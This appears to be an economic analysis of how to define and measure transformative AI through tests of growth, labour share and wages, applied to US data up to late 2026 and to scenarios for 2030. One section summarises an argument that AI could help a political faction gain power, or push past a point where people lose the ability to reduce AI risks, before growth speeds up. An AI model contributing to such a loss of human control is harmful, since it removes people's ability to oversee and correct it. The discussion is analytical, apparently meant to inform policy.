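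Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that the profit rate doubled and that profits took a larger share of income at the expense of both labour and land. After the middle of the nineteenth century, wages grew in line with productivity and the shares stabilised. A gap between wages and output can therefore last for decades without being permanent.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes that labour's share fell much. Using newer data, he agrees that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of earnings. But when he adjusts wages for the prices of what workers produced instead of what they bought, they grew about as fast as productivity in the medium term. On this account, most of the lag in purchasing power came from the difference between the two sets of prices. Crafts concludes that anyone looking for rapid labour-saving technology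 that badly hurt labour's share "must look elsewhere".

Population was also growing quickly. In his earlier review of the period, Crafts suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome in the circumstances. The British case is therefore weak evidence about automation's effect on wages, but it shows that a wage test must specify which prices it uses to adjust wages for inflation. Consumer prices suit a test of what workers can afford, and output prices suit a comparison of wages with productivity.

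### Writing a wage test

The first choice is between average and median pay. Suppose 100 workers each earn $50,000. Machines then outperform 80 of them, whose pay falls to $20,000, while the other 20 become scarce and earn $300,000. The average rises to $76,000, but the median falls by 60 percent. Korinek and Suh describe an extreme version, in which a shrinking group of workers with skills that machines still lack earns more and more while everyone else's pay collapses. Trammell and Korinek caution that AI can also make pay more equal. So far it has narrowed differences in productivity in customer service, coding and writing, and widened them among entrepreneurs in developing countries. A test of what happens to most workers should therefore use the median, and also report the average for comparison with the models.

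A wage test can use either the level of pay or the gap between pay and output per worker. For average pay measured in output prices, the gap adds nothing to the labour-share test, because pay falls behind output per worker exactly when the labour share declines. The level does add information. One workable criterion is that median real pay stays at least a quarter below its previous peak for at least five years, which excludes shorter slumps.

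Wages reach this threshold after about ten years if they fall by 3 percent a year, and after 29 years if they fall by 1 percent. The bout of automation that Korinek and Suh describe would probably meet the criterion too, although wages later recover, so a definition meant to capture only permanent losses needs a longer period. Flat wages would never meet it, but the labour-share test covers them if output keeps growing. A lasting acceleration in pay also counts as a break, and the thresholds for output per worker can be used to identify it.

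Because of taxes and transfers, what people can spend may differ from what they earn. In the earlier example, output per worker rises tenfold to $1 million but the average wage halves to $30,000. A 10 percent tax on the remaining $970,000 per worker, paid out equally, would give each worker another $97,000. Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of computing as ways to share the gains. A definition of transformative AI concerns how machines affect the value of work, so the wage test should use pay before taxes and transfers. Income after transfers measures whether people are better off, which is a separate question.

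Unemployment can hide a fall in wages. Trammell and Korinek note in the longer version of their review that most models assume everyone works, but many people would stop working if wages fell far enough. A wage collapse in these models may therefore appear in reality as mass unemployment.

The average wage of those still employed can rise even when machines reduce the value of some people's work. Suppose half of all workers earn $30,000 and half earn $90,000, so the average is $60,000. If machines reduce the value of the first group's work to $10,000 and they all leave their jobs, the average among the remaining workers is $90,000. But labour income averaged over everyone who used to work has fallen to $45,000. The wage test should therefore come with a second measure, labour income per adult of working age. That measure can also fall because people have become rich enough to stop working,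 so one has to check whether those who left could still have found work at their old pay.

### Growth, labour share and wages together

The table below adapts the summaries in both versions of Trammell and Korinek's review and adds the case of robots that compete for capital. It shows long-run tendencies, assuming that capital grows faster than population and that research shifts from improving workers to improving machines.

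| Kind of automation | Output growth | Labour share | Average wage | Kaldor facts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better machines that remain gross complements to workers | Level gain only | Rises towards 100 percent | One-time rise | Labour share only |
| Gross but imperfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rises ever faster | Both |
| Perfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Flat | Both |
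| Robots that draw capital away from workers | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Falls if robots improve fast enough | Both |
| Machines that build machines, while consumer goods need people (elasticity of one) | Keeps accelerating | Roughly constant | Rises with consumption | Growth only |
| Imperfect substitutes, with land's share constant | Jumps to a higher rate | Falls to zero | Rises if the elasticity is below 1 divided by land's share | Both |
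| Perfect substitutes, with land's share constant | Jumps to a higher rate | Falls to zero | Falls towards zero | Both |
| Perfect substitutes, with an irreplaceable resource | No lasting rise | Falls to zero | Falls towards zero | Labour share only |
| Automated research, with people still essential to production | Anything from a small rise to an explosion | Stays positive | Rises with output | Growth only, if the rise is large |
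| Automated research and production | Explosion in most cases | Falls to zero | Rises if discoveries also make workers more productive | Both |

A definition based only on growth would miss two of these cases, one where machines remain complements and workers gain, and one where an irreplaceable resource limits the machines and workers lose nearly everything. A definition based only on the labour share would miss automated research and machines that build machines, which can both make wages rise very fast. Even when both Kaldor facts stop holding, wages can rise, stay flat or fall.

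Average pay cannot depart from its trend unless output per worker or the labour share also changes, but median pay can. If machines outperformed more than half of all workers, and the rest earned enough more to offset the lost pay, median pay could collapse while growth and the labour share both looked ordinary.

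## What official statistics can and cannot show

The tests for growth, the labour share and wages all rely on published statistics. Whether an economy passes a test can depend on how statisticians construct these figures.

### How statisticians compute real growth

Steel and haircuts have no common physical unit, so statisticians add up spending and then remove changes in price. *Estimating Methods*, a handbook from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US output figures, gives the example of $14 spent on a good whose price has risen by 12 percent since the reference year. The agency records this as a quantity of $12.50. The agency also adjusts prices for quality, so it treats a computer as cheaper if it costs the same as last year's model but does more.

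The growth rate of total output is roughly an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their current shares of spending:

output growth = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, imagines an economy that spends half its income on computers and half on oranges. If it makes 10 percent more computers each year and the same number of oranges, output grows by 5 percent a year. Statisticians used to value every year's output at the prices of one fixed year. Under that method, measured growth in this example would climb towards 10 percent, because computers would keep their old, high price as their numbers grew. In practice, US growth in 1998 was 6.6 percent at 1992 prices but just under 4 percent with updated weights.

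The current US formula calculates growth once at last year's prices and once at this year's, then takes the geometric mean. For computers and oranges the two results are 5.0 and 4.8 percent, so the choice of prices hardly matters, but it would matter a great deal in a growth explosion. If the number of computers rose tenfold in a year and their price fell by 90 percent, output would grow by 450 percent at the old prices, 82 percent at the new ones and 216 percent by the official formula.

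Even when growth is ordinary, official estimates of it for the same period can differ. Gross domestic income, the sum of all incomes from production, should equal GDP, but statisticians compile the two from different data. For the third quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) initially estimated annualised real growth of 4.3 percent in GDP and 2.4 percent in gross domestic income. A definition with a threshold near 5 percent should therefore use the average of the two growth rates over several years.

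### New goods can slow measured growth

GDP growth weights each good by its share of spending, so measured growth depends on what people buy as they become richer. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that measured growth can slow while productive capacity accelerates, because new goods appear and spending moves to goods whose output grows slowly.

In one example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances eventually grows by 1 percent a year. As food becomes plentiful, people value additional food less, so its price falls relative to that of quartets and spending shifts to music. Measured growth is 3 percent when each good accounts for half of spending, and it approaches 1 percent in the long run, even though people have music and as much food as they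 would have had without the invention.

The same thing can happen when machines do all the work. Suppose an economy again starts with food alone, but food production grows by 2 percent a year. Full automation then makes a new good possible and raises productivity in both industries by 30 percent a year. People already have enough food, so they use all the additional capacity for the new good. After 16 years, output is about 67 times as high, and food accounts for about one sixty-seventh of spending.

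Now suppose that productivity in food starts doubling every year, while productivity in the new good stops improving. Each doubling of the quantity of food halves its price, so food's share of spending stays the same. Its contribution to growth is therefore 100 percent divided by 67, or 1.5 percent a year. The official formula, which also uses the new, lower price, gives about 1.1 percent, compared with growth of 2 percent before automation. Without the new good, output would now be doubling every year, although people would be worse off.

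In another of Trammell's models, every good has a finite-time singularity, a definite date at which it becomes free and unlimited. Goods reach this point one after another, but measured growth stays constant because people spend their money on goods that are still scarce. Books already work a little like this. Anyone can open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* at no cost, so readers spend their money on new books.

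Going back to fixed prices would not solve the problem. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at last year's prices would be enormous, though for most purposes the economy would have changed little. The problem arises because rich people buy different things from poor people, not just more of the same things. If everyone had the same tastes and always divided their spending in the same proportions, higher measured output would always mean that people were better off. Because real tastes don't work this way, measured output also depends on the order of events. If the quartets disappeared after 20 years in which they averaged half of spending, measured output would be less than 1.8 times its initial level. An economy that had never had quartets would produce exactly the same amount of food, but its measured output would be 2.7 times the initial level.

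GDP looks more reliable than this because it tracks prosperity in the comparisons people usually make. It is higher in rich countries than in poor ones and higher in booms than in recessions, and it has risen over the centuries along with living standards. Trammell argues that none of these comparisons shows which of two possible futures would be more prosperous.

The effect resembles the familiar weak-link argument, except that no task has to remain with people. It depends on tastes, and measured growth can still explode if enough people keep wanting more of whatever machines can multiply fastest, such as computing power or spacecraft. Trammell thinks that machines will probably be able to do everything eventually, and considers growth a million or more times today's rate a natural central case if they do. But after allowing for bottlenecks and changes in spending, he sees about a one-half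 chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate, which would leave the world at or below Davidson's 30 percent threshold. An economy may therefore fail a growth test even after an enormous change in what it can produce. Passing is stronger evidence of such a change, since growth that fast requires rapid increases in the things people spend money on.

### What output leaves out

Output statistics also have ordinary gaps, which can bias a test in either direction.

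| Gap | Effect on measured growth | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Free services, such as a chatbot without a fee | Too low if people use more of them | Growth test harder to pass |
| Household production | Too high when work moves from homes to firms, too low when it moves back | Either direction |
| Quality improvements that price indexes miss | Too low | Growth test harder to pass, and a test for falling real wages easier |
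| Leisure, health and the environment | Too low if they improve, too high if they deteriorate | Either direction |

AI could easily move work out of the market. A restaurant meal counts in full as output, but a meal cooked at home counts only for its ingredients. Likewise, if someone prepares a tax return with a free AI system instead of paying an accountant, they get the same service, but measured output falls.

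Trammell describes two ways economists have proposed to fill these gaps. One is the GDP-B project, which asks people how much money they would accept to give up a free product. The other is an expanded measure that includes home production. He thinks such gaps are fixable in principle, unlike the problem of changing tastes.

Services missing from official statistics can hide a moderate acceleration in growth more easily than a large one. Suppose that true output grows by 10 percent a year for a decade while measured output grows by 2 percent, and that nothing was missing at the start. By the end of the decade, more than half of output would have to be missing from the statistics. If true output grew by 4 percent a year instead, less than a fifth would have to be missing.

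### Decisive events may come before growth

Even perfect statistics could arrive too late. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to using world output to measure the arrival of powerful AI, and so to Cotra's definition, which is based on a tenfold acceleration. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI would cause both this loss and an acceleration of growth, but the two might require different capabilities and take different amounts of time.

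Machines can speed up the world economy only if they become cheaper than people in many jobs and firms design new products and build factories. But a political faction might gain power with the help of a single AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments could also keep their best systems to themselves, and military power could then shift while economic growth stayed ordinary.

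Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. People outside Europe who relied on faster growth as a warning would have been warned far too late.

Kokotajlo suggests that AI could cause a point of no return before growth noticeably accelerates, but accepts that growth could come first. One reason it might is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe. He answers that a noticeable acceleration might require machines to take over something like 30 percent of human tasks, and that machines able to do so much could probably also cause a point of no return. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and neither side has data on which would come first.

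One defence of an economic definition is that it is meant to describe effects, not to warn of them. This defence is sufficient when the definition is used to settle a bet, support a historical judgment or trigger a policy that deals with the effects themselves. A law that raises benefits after the labour share has collapsed does not require advance warning, though five years may be too long for people who have lost their income to wait for confirmation.

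A definition based on economic effects is a poor guide to when a government should start regulating dangerous systems, and ordinary growth does not show that AI poses no danger. Both questions need a capability test. Financial markets might also react before output does. Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI developers a better indicator than world output, and interest rates may respond to expected growth.

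### Which labour share

The labour share avoids the problem of price indexes because it divides one sum of current dollars by another. But statisticians still have to decide whose pay to count, what counts as pay and which total to divide it by.

The narrowest measure of the labour share counts only wages and salaries. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* put these at 42.8 percent of gross domestic income in 2024, in figures published in December 2025. Supplements such as employer contributions to pensions and health insurance added 9.1 points, for a total of 51.9 percent. A measure limited to wages would fall if employers merely replaced part of the wage with better insurance.

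Employee pay leaves out the income of the self-employed, which is partly a return on their work and partly on their tools, buildings and savings. In 2024 this was 7.0 percent of total income. Counting all of it as labour income raises the labour share to 58.9 percent, which is too high, while counting none of it makes the share too low.

Counting self-employment income as labour income can reverse the long-run trend in the labour share. In 1929 employees received 49.5 percent of gross domestic income, and DBnomics' *Percentage Shares of Gross Domestic Income*, a copy of the official table, puts self-employment income that year at 13.5 percent. Between 1929 and 2024 the employees' share rose by 2.4 points, but the combined share fell by 4.1 points. Many people had moved from farms and small businesses into paid jobs. If AI tools led people to leave their employers and work for themselves,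 the employees' share would fall even if those people earned as much as before.

When calculating the labour share, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits the self-employed with an hourly wage based on what employees earn. This keeps the share from falling automatically when people become self-employed, but it can hide a real fall in their earnings. If AI cut the earnings of freelance translators while employees' wages held up, the estimate would still assign the translators an employee's wage.

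Shares given to staff also complicate the measurement of pay, particularly at AI companies. US statistics generally count these shares as pay when the employee owes income tax on them, at their value on that day. A stock market boom can therefore raise the labour share years after the work was done. Any later rise in the shares' value is a capital gain, which counts as neither pay nor output. Some stock options are taxed differently and may never appear as wages. A definition should follow one official rule consistently, and its users should check whether a few companies' share prices explain any change in the figures.

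### Gross, net and business output

Net income is gross income minus depreciation, the money needed to replace worn-out and obsolete capital. Depreciation was 11.2 percent of gross domestic income in 1950 and 16.5 percent in 2024. In 2024 employees received 62.2 percent of net income. If they had received the same share of net income in 1950, their share of gross income would have been 55.2 percent that year. The rise in depreciation alone would then have lowered their gross share by 3.3 points by 2024.

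AI could strengthen this effect, because computers become obsolete faster than buildings. Annualised growth in real private depreciation rose from 3.2 percent in early 2025 to 4.4 percent in early 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Consumption of Fixed Capital*. If depreciation reached 40 percent of gross income, an extreme case, employees with 62.2 percent of net income would have only 37 percent of gross income, even though the division between them and the owners of capital had not changed. The gross share fits the production functions in most growth models, but a test of who receives the available income needs the net share. A definition based on the gross share should therefore require the net share to fall too.

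National income is also net of depreciation, but it counts what a country's residents earn, including income from abroad. The difference is small for the United States, where dividing 2024 employee compensation of $15,049 billion by national income of $24,197 billion again gives 62.2 percent. In a small country whose residents owned many foreign data centres, national income could grow much faster than domestic income and lower the labour share, even if no job at home had changed.

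Business output leaves out government. Statisticians mostly value government services by what they cost, which is largely pay, so including government makes the labour share more stable. A business measure should show automation sooner, but it does not show whether displaced workers have found jobs in public schools or hospitals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series is one such measure. Fortune (2026) reports a labour share of 53.8 percent on the bureau's measure for the third quarter of 2025. The bureau's index was 1.7 percent higher in the last quarter of 2024 than in that quarter, which implies an earlier share of about 55 percent.

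The measures differ by nearly 28 points for the same country and year:

| Labour share in the United States, 2024 | Percent |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries, gross domestic income | 42.8 |
| All employee compensation, gross domestic income | 51.9 |
| Compensation including an estimate for the self-employed, nonfarm business output (last quarter) | about 55 |
| Employee compensation plus all self-employment income, gross domestic income | 58.9 |
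| Employee compensation, net domestic income | 62.2 |
| Employee compensation plus all self-employment income, net domestic income | 70.5 |

A 30 percent threshold is easier to meet on some of these measures than on others. If labour lost half of its share, the narrowest measure would fall to 21 percent, well below the threshold, but the broadest would fall only to 35 percent and remain above it. It is safer to name one series and require it to fall to half its initial level. The faster test, a 15-point fall within ten years, can likewise be restated as a fall of a quarter over the same period, since 15 points is a quarter of an initial share of 60 percent.

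Revisions can also change the measured labour share. By September 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis had lowered its figure for employees' share in 2024 from 51.9 to 51.4 percent. That half-point revision is small compared with a collapse in the share, but it is nearly a quarter of the decline that Karabarbounis found for a typical recent decade. The test should therefore use the same edition of the data for all years.

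### Measures that are harder to distort

Physical quantities avoid some of these problems. Electricity use, measured in kilowatt-hours, needs no price index and doesn't depend on what people pay for AI services. Trammell suggests energy consumption as an index of how quickly humanity is using up the resources available to it. A definition could use electricity consumption as a check when the growth test is not met. If electricity use doubled every three years while output grew by 2 percent a year, the statistics might be missing a large expansion of capacity. But electric cars and heating also raise electricity use, so a rise should only prompt an investigation. Flat use would not prove that nothing has changed, because more efficient chips do more work with the same power.

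Physical output, such as tonnes of steel, homes completed or robots built, shows whether growth has reached the material economy. This would help distinguish a broad expansion from one that depends on how statisticians adjust software prices for quality. Adding the quantities together would again require choosing weights, so a definition could instead list ten goods in advance and require output of at least five to grow at three times its previous rate. The list would have to leave out goods that people soon have enough of, such as basic foods, and it would miss new goods.

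The capital stock provides evidence about whether machines are driving growth by building more machines. If they are, capital has to grow about as fast as output in the long run. Output growth of 30 percent with capital growth of 3 percent would point to better technology or a measurement error instead. However, the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates the capital stock using assumptions about prices and how quickly equipment loses value. Counts of working robots and AI chips would usefully supplement these estimates, provided they also recorded what each machine could do.

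Hours worked show how much human labour the economy still uses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (August 2026) put annualised output growth in nonfarm business at 1.7 percent for the second quarter and growth in hours at 0.3 percent, so most of the growth came from higher output per hour. A growth test could require that most growth over its whole period come from this source, which would exclude a boom caused mainly by people working more. Total hours per adult, combined with surveys of how many people want more work than they can find, would help a wage test distinguish displacement from chosen leisure.

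## Applying the tests to the record and to scenarios for 2030

By late 2026 the United States had passed none of the tests for growth, the labour share or wages. The labour share had fallen to a record low, but growth and productivity were well within their past range. The scenarios for 2030 are harder to judge, because the most extreme one passes one test, fails another by a fraction of a percentage point and fails several more.

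### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The best-known search for signs of a coming growth explosion is the economist William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He modelled an economy approaching a singularity, by which he meant growth above 20 percent a year, and looked in US statistics for the symptoms that appeared in the model.

In his main example, the number of workers is constant and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year but does not directly make workers more productive. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, and it passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. The shift in income shares would therefore be visible well before an explosion of this kind.

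Nordhaus first applied his six tests to US data ending in about 2015.

| Test | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and the data cannot show on which side | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and only about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up by nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
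| Capital growing ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output was falling slowly | Negative |
| Rising share of computers, software and similar assets in the capital stock | Rising, mostly because of intellectual property | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth that official figures miss | No sign of it in industries that use information technology | Negative |

Even the two positive tests put a singularity about a century away. If capital's share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Income other than workers' pay was 47 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, so at the same pace it would take about 70 years to reach 80 percent. These straight-line projections are poor forecasts because the share would rise faster if machines became much better substitutes for workers, which is the event the tests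 are supposed to detect.

A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity* accepts that some of these results count against an early singularity and, based only on this kind of economic evidence, would put the probability of one by 2100 below one half. The commenter doubts details of the model, such as the slow growth of physical capital, but thinks they hardly affect the conclusion.

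Trammell and Korinek wrote in September 2025 that updating the analysis to that year "does not change these conclusions". One of them had examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little evidence that machines were close to producing more machines without human work. But they caution that if an explosion starts with automated research, the economy could change almost discontinuously, so ordinary statistics are weak evidence that no explosion is near.

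### Twelve indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds nine indicators. It drops the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear whether the ratio would rise or fall. If output is proportional to capital, Y = qK, the ratio K/Y is 1/q, which falls as machines improve. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise because he adjusted capital for quality, so that a better machine counts as more capital.

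For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates how the indicator would have varied if the trend had stopped in 2010. A current value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. The results on 1 July 2026 were:

- Strong evidence: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets.
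- Mild evidence: real interest rates, electricity generation, and two measures of the weight of computers and software in the capital stock.
- Neutral: growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use, and two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain.

If nothing had changed since 2010, one would expect two or three of the twelve to pass the 80th percentile by chance, and six did. But the method counts any rise that continued after 2010 as evidence, even if it began long before modern AI. Both strong results continue upward trends visible in the older data. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

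The supply-chain measures test most directly whether machines can build machines, because if they could, capital's share of the price would approach 100 percent. In electronics that share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier in the century. This agrees with the finding on robot supply chains, but the two results are not independent, because Trammell also works on the Stanford project.

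### The latest US figures

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimated third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the agency raised the figure to 4.3 percent in late November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026), the agency attributed the revision to new data on investment and consumer spending, while President Trump alleged that it was deliberate. The next estimate is due on 23 December.

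An annual rate of 4.3 percent means that output rose by about 1.1 percent in three months. Quarterly rates this high are common but seldom last. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) gave 4.4 percent for the same quarter a year earlier, and growth then fell to 0.2 percent the following quarter.

| US reading, third quarter of 2026 | Latest figure | Comparison |
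|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, annual rate | 4.3 percent | 4.7 percent for the whole of 1999 |
| Output per hour, nonfarm business, over a year | 2.1 percent | 2.2 percent a year since 1947 |
| Output per hour, over the quarter at an annual rate | 3.6 percent | 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Real hourly pay, over a year | 1.0 percent | 0.1 percent in 2023, 2.2 percent in 2024 |
| Labour share, nonfarm business | 53.0 percent | Lowest since the series began in 1947 |
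| Employee pay and benefits, share of gross domestic income | 49.6 percent | 51.4 percent in 2024 |

The first four readings are within past variation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that productivity, or output per hour, has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. This only brings growth back to its average since 1947, and the period starts three years before ChatGPT was released.

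The bureau published its productivity figures before GDP was revised upward and will update them on 8 December. Nonfarm businesses produce about three-quarters of GDP. If the whole revision came from their output, productivity growth over the year would rise from 2.1 to about 2.4 percent, which would not change the result of any test.

The main known gap in the statistics would not change this result either. Epoch AI, a research group, argued in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* in August 2026 that official figures miss most of the income the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. It estimates that US growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, and that the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. A 2-point gap could determine whether growth passes a threshold near 5 percent, but not one of 20 or 30 percent.

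### The falling labour share

Of these measures, only the labour share has moved outside its past range. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (*International Business Times*, December 2026) reports that employees' share of gross domestic income is 49.6 percent. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since 1929, when the share was 49.5 percent.

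The labour share has also fallen quickly. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, it was about 54.7 percent at the end of 2024 and has since fallen 1.7 points in seven quarters, or about a point a year. The fastest decline that Karabarbounis found in any long period since 1929 was 3.9 points per decade. This comparison exaggerates how unusual the recent fall is, because shares move faster over two years than over twenty, and the two recent figures come from different editions of the data.

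Falling at its recent pace of one point a year, the labour share would still not pass the test, which requires it to lose a quarter of its initial level within ten years. A fall of that size, from 54.7 percent to 41 percent, would take nearly 14 years. The other version of the test requires a fall to half the initial level, which would take 27 years.

### What interest rates imply

Output statistics describe the past, while bond prices depend on what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2025 that investors who foresaw explosive growth would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. Rearranging the earlier formula for consumption growth gives

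real interest rate = impatience + η × expected growth of consumption

Suppose impatience is 1 percent a year and η, the preference for steady consumption, is 1. Expected growth of 2 percent then gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. If investors were certain that growth would be 2 percent for five years and 15 percent for the next five, a ten-year bond would have to pay about 9.5 percent.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. It gives a second reason for rates to rise, that better machines raise the return on investment. In July 2026 the yield was "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution", which the lab counts as mild evidence.

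This is fairly strong evidence that investors did not confidently expect explosive growth within ten years, but much weaker evidence about whether they saw a modest chance of it. If they gave the 15 percent path in the example a probability of one in ten, the bond would have to pay only about 3.5 percent, half a percentage point more than if they gave that path no chance. The effect is small because investors care most about the bond's payment in futures where they are not already rich.

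A half-point rise in real rates is also easy to explain in other ways. Heavy government borrowing or a boom in data-centre construction can raise rates even if nobody expects explosive growth. Fear of a catastrophe can also raise them, because people who think one is likely have less reason to save. The test measures only what investors believe, so its usefulness depends on how well they understand AI.

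### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The September 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues shows how the tests would work on an economy that AI changes within a few years. It covers the United States up to the start of 2030 in three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme.

The model divides jobs into cognitive ones, such as management, professional, sales and office work, and all others. Cognitive jobs employ 62 percent of workers and are the only ones directly exposed to AI. Each scenario specifies how much work AI could do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity, and how often it works alone instead of helping a person. It also specifies how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

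| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI has changed | 0 | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI use in which it works alone | – | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
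| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| TFP growth over the past year | 1.0 percent | 1.2 percent | 2.3 percent | 7.3 percent |
| Labour share | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7 percent | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
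| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Wages diverge because the two kinds of work are gross complements. When AI makes cognitive work cheap and plentiful, demand for electricians and nurses' aides grows, and their pay rises. Displaced office workers cannot easily become electricians, so many are unemployed for a time. In the extreme scenario, 18 percent of cognitive workers have no job.

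A simple product comes close to the model's productivity results. Labour receives 60 percent of income, so the gain in TFP is roughly

0.6 × share of work changed × gain on that work

with the gain measured as a logarithm (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 in the three scenarios). This gives 0.7, 3.2 and 14 percent, while the model itself gives 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4. GDP rises by more than TFP because investment rises too. In the extreme scenario the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

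Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of people's work and that firms used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. With these values, the same product would put the total gain in TFP so far at about 0.3 percent, which is too small to see in national figures. All three scenarios start from this point, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

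The product can also be used to estimate how much of the recent fall in the labour share is due to AI. Scaling the scenarios down to 1.4 percent of work implies that AI has lowered the share by a total of 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. The measured share fell by 1.7 points in less than two years. If the model is roughly right, most of that fall had other causes, even though the pace of about a point a year matches the average in the substantial scenario. The model could be wrong, most likely because AI use has spread further than the surveys behind the 1.4 percent figure suggest.

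### Scoring the record and the scenarios

The next table applies each test to the record and to the three scenarios. For the growth tests, it gives the rate in the final year.

| Test | Record to late 2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth three to five times its average (3.6 to 6 percent), sustained | No, no break in trend | No, 1.2 percent | No, 2.3 percent | Rate reached at 7.3 percent, duration unknown |
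| Tenfold growth (20 percent, from a US base of 2) | No | No, 2.4 percent | No, 5.4 percent | No, 15.4 percent |
| Growth of 30 percent | No | No | No | No |
| Accelerating growth (five-year averages that keep rising, the last above 10 percent) | No | No | No | Not yet, about 8 percent for 2025 to 2030 |
| Labour share down by a quarter within ten years | No, but at a record low | No, down 1 percent | No, down 6.5 percent | Just missed, down 24.7 percent |
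| Labour share down by half | No | No | No | No |
| Median real pay a quarter below its peak for five years | No, average pay is rising | No | No | No, down about 6 percent |

The record and the two milder scenarios fail every test. The substantial scenario is one of these two, even though its growth of 5.4 percent would exceed that of any year in the 1990s technology boom and its labour share would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the previous four decades. An economy could therefore change this quickly without AI counting as transformative.

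The tests give different results for the extreme scenario mainly because their thresholds are so far apart. TFP growth of 7.3 percent is above the whole range that Brynjolfsson and colleagues require, while US growth of 15.4 percent is about half the world growth rate that Davidson requires.

Even the TFP result could fail the test if faster growth has to last. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, AI has changed about half of all cognitive work. Changing the rest, with the same gain on each task, would add roughly as much to TFP again, and at the 2030 pace this would take about two and a half years. Growth would then fall back, leaving a large one-time gain in the level of TFP. For growth to stay high, AI would have to keep getting better at the tasks it already does, or robots would have to take over physical work. The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

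The labour-share result is too close to the threshold to mean much. The share falls by 14.8 points, and a fall of 15 would meet the speed requirement. If the share kept falling, the drop would reach 15 points early in 2030, and the share would then have to stay low for five years to pass the test. The result also depends on how readily investors supply more capital, which Korinek and colleagues could not measure.

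| Extreme scenario, 2030 | Capital hard to expand (elasticity of 1) | Main version (elasticity of 3) | Capital unlimited at a fixed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +21 percent | +32 percent | +43 percent |
| Labour share | 41.2 percent | 45.2 percent | 49.1 percent |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | −9 percent | +10 percent | +30 percent |

If capital is scarce, the economy reaches the labour-share threshold and average pay falls below what it would have been without AI. GDP is higher if capital is unlimited, but the economy is much further from the threshold, so the version with the most growth is the least transformative by the labour-share test.

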